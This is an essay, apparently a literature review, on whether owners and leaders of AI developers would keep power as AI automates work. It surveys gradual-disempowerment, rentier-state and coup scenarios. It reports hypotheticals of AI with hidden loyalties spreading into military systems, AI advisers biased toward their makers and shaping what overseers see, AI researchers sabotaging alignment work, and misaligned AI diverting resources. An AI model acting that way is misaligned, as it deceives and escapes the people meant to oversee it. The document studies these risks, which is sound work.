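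The comparison has limits, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the paper's conclusion, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that ordinary people's influence depends more on what they could do if a government went too far, such as strike or rebel. He thinks the paper covers rebellion too briefly. But rebellion would be hopeless against a robot army, and people without jobs can't put pressure on a government by striking.

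Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela, all rentier states, had taken over their oil industries by 1980. A government that depended on AI companies for nearly all its money would have a strong motive to take them over too. Their shareholders could therefore lose their wealth to a government long before they lost anything to AI.

In the relative stage, the state may seem to work better. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, according to Wiblin's highlights from the interview. Politicians who use AI advisers will be more effective, and voters will feel better represented. Many candidates will promise to protect jobs from AI, but once elected they will find no workable way to slow automation. Voters can replace them with candidates who make the same promise.

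The absolute stage is worse. If people live on a basic income, the main way to get richer is to persuade the government to give their group more. Duvenaud thinks a state could not survive if 30–40% of its people had unlimited time to block roads. It would restrict protest, and since it no longer needed people to get to work, it could restrict their movements without losing much. Governments would also be unlikely to let citizens use an AI that could organise an effective campaign against them, so the public would have only a weaker version.

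Duvenaud acknowledges that this argument isn't conclusive. People would also have a reason to cooperate, since they could campaign together for a larger basic income for everyone.

### AI companies gain first

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments that might try to protect wages, and a public that might dislike automation and refuse to buy from companies with no human staff. Friendlier laws and public opinion would then let companies replace more people and make more profit.

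Workers lose income first. Citizens then lose leverage, because their taxes and their threat to stop working both depended on having jobs. Politicians keep their offices but increasingly pass on what AI systems advise. The paper describes these changes as overlapping, and their order could differ between countries.

AI developers are in an unusually good position because they earn revenue when other companies automate. A supermarket that automates saves on wages but has to pay a developer for the AI. The paper doesn't make this point, and it doesn't discuss developers' staff either. By its logic, researchers and engineers lose their income like other workers when AI can do their jobs, though many of them also own shares.

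The companies' own trouble starts with competition. *Position* states in its plain-language summary that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who don't. Mowshowitz thinks this relies on an assumption that the paper should have made explicit. In his view, owners could in principle keep direct control of their AI systems, but those who insist on it will lose to owners who give it up, because systems that act on their own are more efficient. He added this after the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper as if humans would control every AI they owned.

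In an online discussion, one defender of the paper illustrated this with two teams of humans and AIs. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's humans ask for the same, but only if they are certain to stay in charge. The team that is more powerful at that point survives. The defender expected team A to win, with its humans no longer in power.

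The example assumes that only one team can survive, which is rarely true of companies. A developer that checks its AI's work carefully might keep a smaller but profitable business, as many cautious banks do. The argument is strongest where being slightly behind is disastrous, and people at AI developers often believe their own race is like that. In such a race, the careful developer's owners would lose their money, while the reckless developer's leaders would lose control. Critch's boards are in much the same situation as team A. They stop meeting their automated chief executives because the meetings slow the company down.

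### Whether leaders are in charge now

In the same discussion, Kulveit argued that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions more than they direct them. They do what makes the company grow or keeps the state strong, and they avoid harming shareholders or citizens too blatantly. They also pursue some of their own interests and give way to pressure. In return, the institution gives them power, money and status. Kulveit thinks most of this bargain is unconscious, so leaders sincerely believe in what they are doing. He added that he wasn't claiming leaders don't matter.

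Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer privately thinks the industry is moving too fast. If she slowed down, the company would lose customers and some of its best researchers, and the board might look for a replacement more willing to keep pace. So she carries on, and within a year or two she has found good reasons for doing so. If an AI later takes over the company's strategy, it will also pursue growth, so she may hardly notice the change.

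Kulveit offers this as his impression of how power works and gives no data. Founders who hold most of the votes fit it less well, because no board can dismiss them. But if he is broadly right, the leaders of AI developers have less control to lose than their titles suggest, and there may be no single day when they lose it. That would also help explain why they might not defend themselves. In AI 2027, Agent-5 has to win the leaders' trust before it can run the company, whereas the leaders Kulveit describes have been following something other than their own judgement for years.

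Good advice from AI might still save leaders. The paper assumes that AI can be aligned, so a worried leader could ask an AI whether the company was drifting out of human control. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. His main reservation is that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to agree on how to stop it, as they did before the First World War.

Kulveit questions what the AI would be allowed to say. He imagined an AI that politely confirms that its user is on the way to disempowerment and that only massive government reform would help. The AI can't assist with that reform, because doing so would break the law and other AIs are watching it, so it offers mental health advice instead.

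That is plausible for an ordinary citizen, but less so for a president or the head of an AI company, who could demand a franker adviser. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says the paper gives little argument for why such people would lose power if AI were aligned.

### Owners as aristocrats

Duvenaud expects the human owners of an enormous machine economy to be in a weak position, since they would neither produce anything nor understand what was going on. He compares them to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the new entrepreneurs personally. The country then became far richer, but as far as he understands, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer. He also compares the owners to kings, who once held nearly all the power and became figureheads.

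The comparison with aristocrats fits people whose money is in something other than AI better than it fits an AI developer's shareholders. Aristocrats lost ground because they owned the old source of wealth, whereas the shareholders own the new one, as mill owners did. Duvenaud's own example fits this distinction. He said that an ordinary person who wanted to bet on AI couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, which were both private at the time.

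The owners of AI developers would become the aristocrats later, if AI systems could own property. Wiblin suggested that the most productive and charismatic beings in society were unlikely to go without legal rights forever, and Duvenaud agreed. Once AI systems could keep their earnings, they might invest them better than people do, and their share of the world's wealth would grow. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting a small share of the proceeds indefinitely, and even a small share of such an economy could be a fortune.

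He doesn't expect the process to run its full course. He thinks people will most likely lose influence gradually for a while, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then lose the rest quickly through a coup or misaligned AI. A coup leader today has to win over the soldiers, but with a robot army he would only need administrator access. Some of a developer's leaders or staff might have that access, so they would either take power themselves or be the first people the new rulers arrested.

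Duvenaud puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. He counts as doom any future in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are technically alive, so the figure isn't comparable with estimates of extinction.

### No dates, and no account of the developers' fall

Kulveit and colleagues don't say when any of this would happen. Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years, and cites two estimates from early 2025. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought the process could take five to ten years. The researcher known as Davidad expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, but extinction only after 10 to 20. On Davidad's numbers, an owner could have five to 19 years of wealth without any real power to shape the future.

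The paper also never explains how an AI developer itself would lose power. It describes competition, dependence on AI advice and institutions that no longer need people, but leaves readers to apply these to the developers. Its account of how a worker loses income is therefore much more detailed than anything it says about how a chief executive loses control.

The remedies proposed in "Gradual Disempowerment" would affect developers sooner. They include a progressive tax on revenue from AI, compulsory human oversight of important decisions, and limits on what AI systems may own. The tax would cost developers' owners money while they were gaining most, but the limits on ownership might later protect them from competition by their own products. Mowshowitz supports the tax but asks how anyone would collect it once nearly all income came directly or indirectly from AI. The paper acknowledges that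 nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual path that ends in collapse. By 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack smart fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for an adequate basic income. Citizens and workers are therefore harmed first, while AI capabilities are concentrated in a few technology conglomerates and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and riots and wars follow. Kasirzadeh doesn't say what happens to the conglomerates, but their computers need electricity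 and their owners' wealth is largely in the markets that crashed.

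## Writings in which AI owners gain while others lose

In most of the scenarios so far, owners get rich and then lose control of what they own. Other writers describe AI that keeps obeying its owners, so other people lose out but the owners don't. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, for example, the AI obeys a committee of executives and officials. Drago and Laine (2025) give a more general account in *The Intelligence Curse*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the idea that institutions treat people well partly because the institutions need people. But they expect humans to control the winning companies and states, "at least for a while".

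"The Intelligence Curse" describes a scenario in which people who don't own AI lose out. Once AI does the work, powerful companies and states get no return from educating, employing or looking after people, so they stop doing it.

### Executives go last

Drago and Laine use "pyramid replacement" to describe how a large office-based firm automates itself, replacing its staff with AI from the many junior employees at the bottom up to the few executives at the top.

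In Drago and Laine's example, a chief executive in 2030 can buy an AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee, for $10,000 a year. Few firms fire everyone at once, because the system still has glitches and mass layoffs look bad. Instead they hire fewer graduates, and then none. They use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to lay off the most junior staff. Shareholders see rivals doing the same and push for more, until AI does almost every job. Eventually senior managers only slow the AI down, and the executives, who make the decision and naturally favor themselves, decide that the firm needs nobody else.

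In a few firms, the board then notices that AI also runs the company better than the chief executive, and removes the executives too. Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step. They think long-range planning, taste and local knowledge could keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years.

In this scenario, technology companies automate early, perhaps after one or two more leaps in AI performance, and software engineers are among the easiest people to replace. An AI developer's staff should therefore be among the first to go, since it is a technology company full of software engineers and gets each new model first. Its shareholders are in a much better position because they keep their ownership even in the last step, when the board fires the executives on their behalf.

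Star researchers also lose their bargaining power. Today, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money, because talented people are rare, their ability is hard to judge, and they often care more about the work than the pay. An AI that matches the best human researchers can run in a million copies, so anyone who can afford the chips can have one. The human researchers keep only what they own by then. Drago and Laine imagine a future in which people explain a family's power by saying that an uncle was "technical staff at OpenAI".

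In Drago and Laine's scenario, people's wealth at the moment of automation fixes their place in society, because nobody can work their way up afterwards. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would redistribute much, since in the past only war, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced inequality. Their best case is a world that resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, while in a worse case AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy. They also cite researcher Matthew Barnett's guess that there is a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045.

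### What oil states do with the money

Drago and Laine also use the comparison with rentier states. Like oil, advanced AI takes enormous capital to exploit, and a few organisations control it.

Not every rentier state neglects its people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were poor countries that came under long-lived autocrats in the 1970s, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small entourage kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

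Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers provided public services to head off a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine think such threats would rarely work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every plot and put down an uprising with drones. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions that exist before the money arrives.

"The Intelligence Curse" suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies approaches the shares from oil, the curse is taking hold.

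In this economy, AI developers become what Drago and Laine call "the new rentiers". They sell AI to every company and government that wants to replace workers, and they also try to take over their customers' businesses. If they succeed, they will have economic power that only states have had. The state depends on taxes from them, so its best investment is helping them build better models. A government that taxed them heavily to fund a basic income could fall behind other countries.

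The oil comparison also implies a risk for a developer's owners, since several oil states took over their oil industries. Drago and Laine group states and companies together as "powerful actors" and don't say which would win.

Competition could also reduce the owners' gains. Drago and Laine expect AI to improve gradually enough that no single developer gets an unbeatable lead. If several developers sell similar products, prices should fall, and more of the money might go to landlords and energy companies, which Drago and Laine also list among the winners.

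### OpenAI without its employees

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025) turns this idea into a scenario with dates and real company names. L Rudolf L is Laine's pen name, and Drago and Laine describe the scenario as roughly their median forecast, so the two works are not independent evidence for each other.

In the scenario, companies mostly stop hiring software engineers in 2026, though few people lose jobs they already have. In late 2027, Anthropic's leaders tell President Trump that they have built human-level AI, but the officials present don't quite see why this model matters so much. By 2028, OpenAI is worth about $10 trillion, the same as Microsoft, and Anthropic is worth about $3 trillion. Nobody has a clear idea what humans will do in the economy, but the question doesn't feel pressing to the labs' leaders and researchers because they are all multimillionaires.

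In one scenario, OpenAI has got rid of almost all its human employees by 2030. They had been useful because they knew things nobody had written down, but the newest model can work these out for itself very quickly.

Most other office workers in rich countries still have their jobs. They check on the AIs, approve some decisions because the law or a contract requires it, and spend the rest of the day on office politics and their phones. Their employers could in principle fire them, but can't tell which ones are essential. Mass layoffs also attract online mobs, and occasionally a former employee starts an AI-powered revenge cult. The companies are making plenty of money, so they simply don't replace people who retire.

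An accountant at an ordinary firm therefore keeps a job longer than an engineer at OpenAI, though the engineer is presumably much richer. Young people looking for their first job and countries such as India and the Philippines lose the most. Western companies can replace a foreign call centre with AI without trouble at home, and many do so years before they replace their own staff.

People with capital do well with little effort. Someone can put $100,000 a year into many AI-run businesses and earn somewhat more than the stock market would pay, even though most of the businesses fail. These returns shrink as more people try it. Owning a company that sells the AI looks like a much better investment.

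The labs' leaders still make real strategic decisions in about 2030, although they delegate more each year. The labs have less political power than their valuations suggest. They need the government's help with grid connections, building permits, tariffs on chips and defence contracts, so from 2026 they generally follow its hints. Technology moguls are on the losing side of a Republican power struggle in 2028, and the public turns against them. In China, the Communist Party makes the big decisions about AI from the start. It later automates most of the army, partly so that unreliable soldiers can't threaten its control.

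### Where everyone stands in 2040

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* stops mentioning AI companies in the mid-2030s. One reader took this to mean that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had replaced the US government, since nobody had nationalised them and they would have the robots to enforce their will. Laine disagreed, arguing that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and that there is one government but several competing labs.

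The reader thought the government would move too slowly, because by the time a company could automate everyone's job, it could also build an army that the government couldn't beat and persuade the public that it would rule better. Laine's point about competing labs answers this fairly well as long as the labs stay roughly level. If one lab got far ahead, the government would need to act before it fully understood what that lab could do.

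Another reader questioned the scenario's pace. AI research speeds up enormously after 2028, but the physical economy changes over decades, and this reader expected robots to multiply far faster. Laine replied that by then intelligence is no longer the bottleneck for most things. If the reader is right, politicians would have much less time to notice the threat.

In 2040, the US government and the Chinese Communist Party appear to have outlasted the labs as centres of power. How they treat people with no economic value depends mostly on how the two political elites see themselves. American leaders see themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as guardians of a civilisation. The Party commits to keeping at least one billion Han Chinese people in existence forever. Laine compares this influence of self-image to Britain's campaign against slavery, which, on one historian's account,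 owed more to Britons' pride in being a free people than to concern for the enslaved.

The scenario doesn't cover what happens to OpenAI's shareholders. Someone who owned a large stake in 2028 could still be very rich in 2040, but would depend on a government that needs their company's cooperation less than it once did. Each AI obeys its user, but their combined effect increasingly favours whatever spreads fastest, so even the governments are not fully in charge.

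### Company leaders and presidents as rival usurpers

A company's leaders might try to seize power before they know whether the government will take over. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, sets out the main ways power could become concentrated, for readers choosing a career.

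Like Duvenaud, Hadshar argues that AI could let a plotter seize power without winning over soldiers and officials. Davidson compares the danger to an AI takeover, except that the AI seizes power for the people who control it instead of for itself.

80,000 Hours describes three ways someone could get control of enough military AI for a coup:

- A government trains the systems to obey the head of state or another official, where it should have trained them to obey the law.
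- Someone gives AI a secret loyalty, of the kind that tempts a few people in AI 2027. The AI passes it on to the systems it helps to build, until some of them are running the army.
- A company or country with a big lead in hacking breaks into many military systems at once.

A president is best placed to use the first method, and the leaders of an AI developer are best placed to use the second. A developer with much better AI than anyone else might be able to hide a secret loyalty from every outside inspector. So far, researchers have only trained AI systems to have simple hidden goals that are easy to detect.

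A coup might not need a large force. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army stayed out of it. Soldiers may stay out because they are confused, fear bloodshed or believe the plotters have already won, and AI could help plotters create that belief. However, mature democracies have almost never had coups, and seizing one government falls far short of ruling the world.

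The head of state and the company leaders are each other's most dangerous rivals. A president could arrest a chief executive with the help of loyal military AI, but could be removed if the chief executive's AI already ran the army. 80,000 Hours notes that giving officials more oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder but could make a government coup easier. Warnings about coups might also encourage someone to stage one before a rival does.

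Staff are a safeguard too, since an engineer who finds that an AI has a secret loyalty can report it. 80,000 Hours recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, along with outside audits and tighter internal security. Whistleblower protection becomes less effective as companies automate. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal AI in 2026 would probably need several engineers to keep quiet, but a company like Laine's OpenAI of 2030 would have hardly any engineers who could report it.

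Finally, the plotters have to trust their own AI. If they suspect it is misaligned, they might not give it an army, because it could turn on them. Better alignment would remove the danger of an AI takeover, but it would also remove this obstacle to the plotters.

### Power without a plot

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. 80,000 Hours distinguishes deliberate power grabs from economic forces, which can make a company rich enough to ignore the government. It calls a third cause "epistemic interference", in which most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. This interference can be deliberate, or it can arise because AI advisers turn out slightly biased towards the companies that trained them. Experts disagree about which cause matters most, and each can make the others worse.

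In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, an invented company called Apex AI builds an AI in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, worried about China, puts all American AI development under an Oversight Council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, Paradox AI. The merged company would have 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that China would overtake the United States if he blocked the merger, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get a persuasive case for it from models made by Apex or Paradox.

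By 2035 the US economy has tripled. The two companies' executives could seize the council openly, but they don't need to, because their AI drafts most of the proposals and decides what information the other members see.

In this story the president and the six other council members had the formal authority to stop Apex, at least until the merger. They failed because everything they knew about Apex came from Apex's systems. An independent AI adviser of similar quality might have saved them, and Paradox could have provided one if it had stayed a competitor. For a similar reason, 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and outside auditors access to the best models.

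The difference between a deliberate plot and accidental drift matters for prevention. An audit can uncover a secret loyalty, and a court can convict the person who built it into a model. If Apex's models had become biased by accident, there might be nobody to convict, and the executives could sincerely believe the models' advice was good.

A developer might also become richer than the rest of the world combined. 80,000 Hours notes that companies and governments now spend roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, and AI could take over much of that work. But to outgrow everyone else, the company or its country would have to start with over half of the world economy, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Its own factions might later use the same methods against one another. Rivals could prevent this by catching up, which would be easier if AI did not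 speed up its own development very much.

80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration of power is far from guaranteed, because almost everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful today, and they will resist if they can see it coming.

### Is concentrated rule the default?

A more pessimistic forum post from 2026 gives a 55–65% chance that within 20 years, ten or fewer organisations will hold over 60% of the world's economic power, in a way that democratic methods can't reverse. This could happen without anyone seizing power, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. The author thinks successful alignment could make this outcome more likely, because obedient AI is a better tool for its owner.

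The argument is mainly about timing. People take a year or two to see job losses as a general crisis, and legislators take another two or three to respond. Meanwhile, AI companies spend more on lobbying, which weakens new laws and the enforcement of old ones. The public could still strike or boycott while it organised against earlier monopolies, but in this scenario the job losses that alert people also take away their power to do either.

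In the author's simulation of this process, the chance to intervene ends in about 2027, and the labs' share of power passes 60% between about 2031 and 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers.

The author lists several weaknesses. The simulation assumes smooth growth, ignores limits on energy and treats the labs as roughly one group, although American and Chinese labs compete. The 60% threshold is simply a choice, and the effect of lobbying on laws is the part with the least evidence. The dates could be wrong by three to five years. The simulation also relies on METR's finding from early 2025 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and a faster pace would bring the dates forward.

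The probabilities are also questionable. The author gives competing autocracies, a sudden public awakening, physical limits on AI and successful reform a combined total of about 50%. Added to the 55–65%, this exceeds 100% unless some of these outcomes overlap. Physical limits might only delay the result, but successful reform would presumably prevent it.

Treating the labs as one group also hides which of them would win. A developer in third place might lose its business to the leader, and an antitrust case could break up the leader. The author says that an antitrust case brought before a lab dominated the market would be a reason to lower the estimate. The winners might not get what they wanted either. The chief executive of a leading lab could mean well, make a series of reasonable decisions, and still be unable to deliver the good outcome they had been working for.

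## Could the people who run AI companies lose control too?

Few of these writers doubt that workers and citizens could lose influence even if AI does what its users want, but they disagree about whether the people at the top could too. In 2021 Christiano asked Critch how shareholders with loyal AI systems could end up with nothing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asked much the same about presidents and the heads of AI companies.

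### A few dozen people with honest advisers

Davidson accepts that AI could leave most people with little power while capital owners, executives and officials gain. But he finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the chief executives of AI companies would lose power too, unless the AI is misaligned.

One reason is that there are few of them. Davidson expects a small number of countries and companies to dominate, with dozens of people in control. These people would also deal with one another repeatedly. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. If they expect to play many rounds, each can punish a betrayal later, so cooperating can be the better choice. Two chief executives who agreed to stop handing decisions to AI might keep the deal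 because each could resume doing so if the other cheated.

Davidson also expects leaders to want a truthful superintelligent assistant, which they could have once alignment is solved. The assistant could warn them if they were about to lose control and help them negotiate a way out.

Owners would also have the money. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to whoever owns the capital. AI systems might earn wages of their own, but people can quickly build more computers and run more copies, which could push those wages down to the cost of keeping the systems running. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the excess at over 50%.

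Davidson's argument about ownership assumes that owners keep control of their AIs, but Mowshowitz expects many people to make theirs fully independent, whether or not any AI escapes. Davidson understands why someone might do this out of sympathy for an AI, but doesn't see why competition would force it, since an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. That works only if the AI hands over the money when nobody is checking, so the argument depends on alignment too.

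Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who put the chance of those outcomes at 40% would put this one at 4%, which is still high for a permanent loss. The ratio is an impression from notes that Davidson wrote after a couple of days with the paper and calls very rough.

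### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the other side. He imagines about 20 frontier AI companies, with the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East each developing their own AI. Hundreds of smaller firms adapt and sell the models. The AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power. It gives its user a little value and spends over 99% of the resources on its own goals. People who refuse to use it still fall behind.

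People then adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. They decide that an AI has every right to make paperclips, or that AI is humanity's proper successor, or that they don't care what happens 20 years from now. People can still buy honest AI, but most dismiss its warnings as personal attacks. A few sensible investors hold on to some control by using the same misaligned AI as everyone else, but their share of the economy keeps shrinking.

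In this scenario, hundreds of senior staff, officials and owners would have to agree to stop. They don't expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to try. Countries also can't verify a deal, because an American AI would have to inspect a Chinese AI's training data and code before trusting it to keep a promise. China would refuse because the American AI might pass on what it learned.

A second version assumes that alignment has been solved, and it applies especially well to AI developers. Truthful AI makes the companies that sell it look bad, so they stop offering it. They don't want to admit this even internally, and eventually their own owners and employees have no truthful AI to ask.

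Davidson found both versions coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and this might carry over to things they can't. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest model, and a company could keep one for its own use. He also doubts that AI would stay half aligned for years, because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a human. If those researchers sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

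If there were only three AI companies, their chief executives could meet and agree to slow down, but any of them might also be strong enough to attempt a coup. Having 20 companies would make both the agreement and a coup harder.

### Aligned with the president or with the government?

Kulveit replied that the argument depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks everyone could lose control to AI that is aligned in the sense that it does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous. He agrees with Davidson only if "aligned" means something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity would want if it had thought everything through.

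Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it serves the US government in general, the humans in office will end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

An AI developer also has to choose whether its own AI serves the company or the chief executive. An AI that serves the company may find that the company would grow faster without its chief executive. If the AI serves the chief executive instead, the board could lose the ability to dismiss them.

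Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. The first question is hardest to answer when a founder holds most of the votes, because the founder can have the company build an AI that obeys them. A hired chief executive would need the board's approval to do the same.

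Kulveit gave Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as an example of authority that remains only in name. It descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king then had a large say in the charges and could spend the money, but he no longer can.

Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I went against Parliament and was beheaded, and James II later lost his throne. After Louis XVI was executed in France, British kings gave up their remaining power when Parliament asked. If AI followed that pattern, it would violently overthrow some governments before the others surrendered, which is much closer to a takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

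The same reader did see persuasion as one quieter cause. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, whose work was hostile to it, because nobody on the aristocracy's side was as witty. AI systems could likewise talk leaders into giving up power if they produced all the best writing. But AI would make wit less scarce than it was in the 18th century, so even a poorly funded group could publish equally entertaining arguments for keeping humans in charge.

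### How would shareholders lose their purchasing power?

In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader asked how the paper's scenario could turn out badly for people with a lot of capital. The reader assumed that AI systems mostly don't tell outrageous lies, that nobody gives them strong property rights before being confident that they are aligned, and that no war threatens to destroy humanity. The reader was far from certain of the first assumption, and saw perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme against them.

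If all three hold, shareholders should get most of what AI-run companies earn. Companies today mostly work for their shareholders' benefit, even though few shareholders understand them. Rich people who wanted to fund art, or fill the world with happy lizards, could probably still do so. If people were starving while the state built gold statues of AI gods, a politician could presumably win an election by promising to stop building them. The reader asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with AI systems instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

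One of the paper's authors answered that owners already know very little. The author had little idea what their own shares were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. Competition would then make the damage hard to stop, because a chief executive who finds a harmful department can close it at her own company but not at every rival. The author mostly agreed with the three assumptions and expected the one about AI rights to fail first.

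This explains how a shareholder could lose effective control of a company, but not how she would lose her purchasing power, because she would still receive her dividends even if she were bewildered. The reader thought something else would have to go wrong first, such as an aggressively anti-capitalist state coming to power.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, went further and argued that people at the top wouldn't even need to coordinate, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their power and would each reject an arrangement that took it away. He doesn't object to AI making every decision in a company, as long as humans decide how to spend the profits.

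Greenblatt considered an extreme case in which industry grows so fast that its heat boils the oceans. Anyone who refused to take part might fall far behind. He thought that even then, keeping humans alive would take only a tiny fraction of the world's resources, especially if they agreed to live as simulated minds on computers. Owners would keep control through their AI representatives, though most of the living world might be gone.

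He also reworked the example of the two teams, in which the team that insists on keeping its humans in charge loses. Suppose two companies are racing, and the careful one is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. With no delay, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it spends a month on alignment, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a 2/6 chance. If that month of work succeeds half the time, the chance that it wins with aligned AI is 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6, which is a third of its original chance of winning.

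Greenblatt thinks a company faces this cost only once, and afterwards its AI can compete as ruthlessly as any other while still deferring to its owners. The person who proposed the two teams expected the cost to continue, because showing that each new AI is safe would remain extremely expensive, and companies that skipped this step would win. If Greenblatt is right, at least some owners could stay in control indefinitely, but if the cost continues, careful owners would have to keep outcompeting reckless ones.

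Good advice might not help either, because leaders can ignore it. Another commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Someone else replied that leaders who ignore good advice would lose influence to those who take it, so some humans would still be in charge. Even then, a chief executive who prefers flattery to good advice could lose control.

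One co-author said the disagreement was partly about whether cooperation problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. For example, small states in an arms race might each have a superb AI diplomat. The co-author wasn't sure whether the diplomats would end the race or start a new one to make the first binding threat.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The Industrial Revolution, which Duvenaud also uses as a comparison, is a partial test of whether owning capital preserves control. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that landowning aristocrats entered it with most of the capital and control of the political system. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, which should have favored the aristocrats. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best, and in many countries they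 lost their position peacefully.

Millidge gives several reasons. Land had been the main form of capital, but the new fortunes came from factories and infrastructure. Aristocrats couldn't easily protect themselves by investing in a bit of everything, because most of the growth went to new firms. Many industrialists started with a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and paid for the next with the profits, so they needed little money from aristocrats.

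Landlords were also bad at judging how much rent a factory could pay. They knew roughly what each field would yield, so they could set a farmer's rent to take nearly all the surplus. But an industrialist knew much more than the landlord about what a factory on the same field would earn, and kept the profit left after rent. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up their own capital in the same way, from gains that human owners fail to notice.

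Even small losses of ownership compound over repeated rounds of growth. If the original owners keep 99% of their share in each round, they have about 37% of it left after 100 rounds. If they keep only half, they have about 3% left after five. Millidge suspects that existing owners keep less than half of the new value today, and faster growth would fit more rounds into each year.

An AI developer's shareholders already own the new kind of capital, but another kind could follow that they don't own. Millidge also argues that managers usually have far more control over a company than its investors do. This gives an AI developer's chief executive an advantage over its shareholders for now, but AI systems would have the advantage over both once they manage companies. Millidge thinks humans could pass the practical point of no return long before they own less than AI does.

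Readers of the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about how well old elites had kept their wealth. One said the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A third noted that individual aristocrats often profited from industry, and some became industrialists. These aristocrats had no strong reason to defend their class, and the same may be true of the owners of competing AI developers.

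The most serious objection was that if people could build AI that was both competitive and strongly aligned, human owners would have a loyal workforce. It would be as if aristocrats with a third of the capital also had a third of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, whereas real mill owners were trying to enrich themselves. The aristocrats' history is therefore a better guide to a world in which AI systems can keep what they earn.

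Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI, and expects it to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in AI autonomy. He also assumes a peaceful transition lasting many decades or even centuries, far slower than in AI 2027. He doesn't think the aristocrats' descendants are badly off, and expects that a minor rich person with a country house today lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago.

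### Getting richer while owning less

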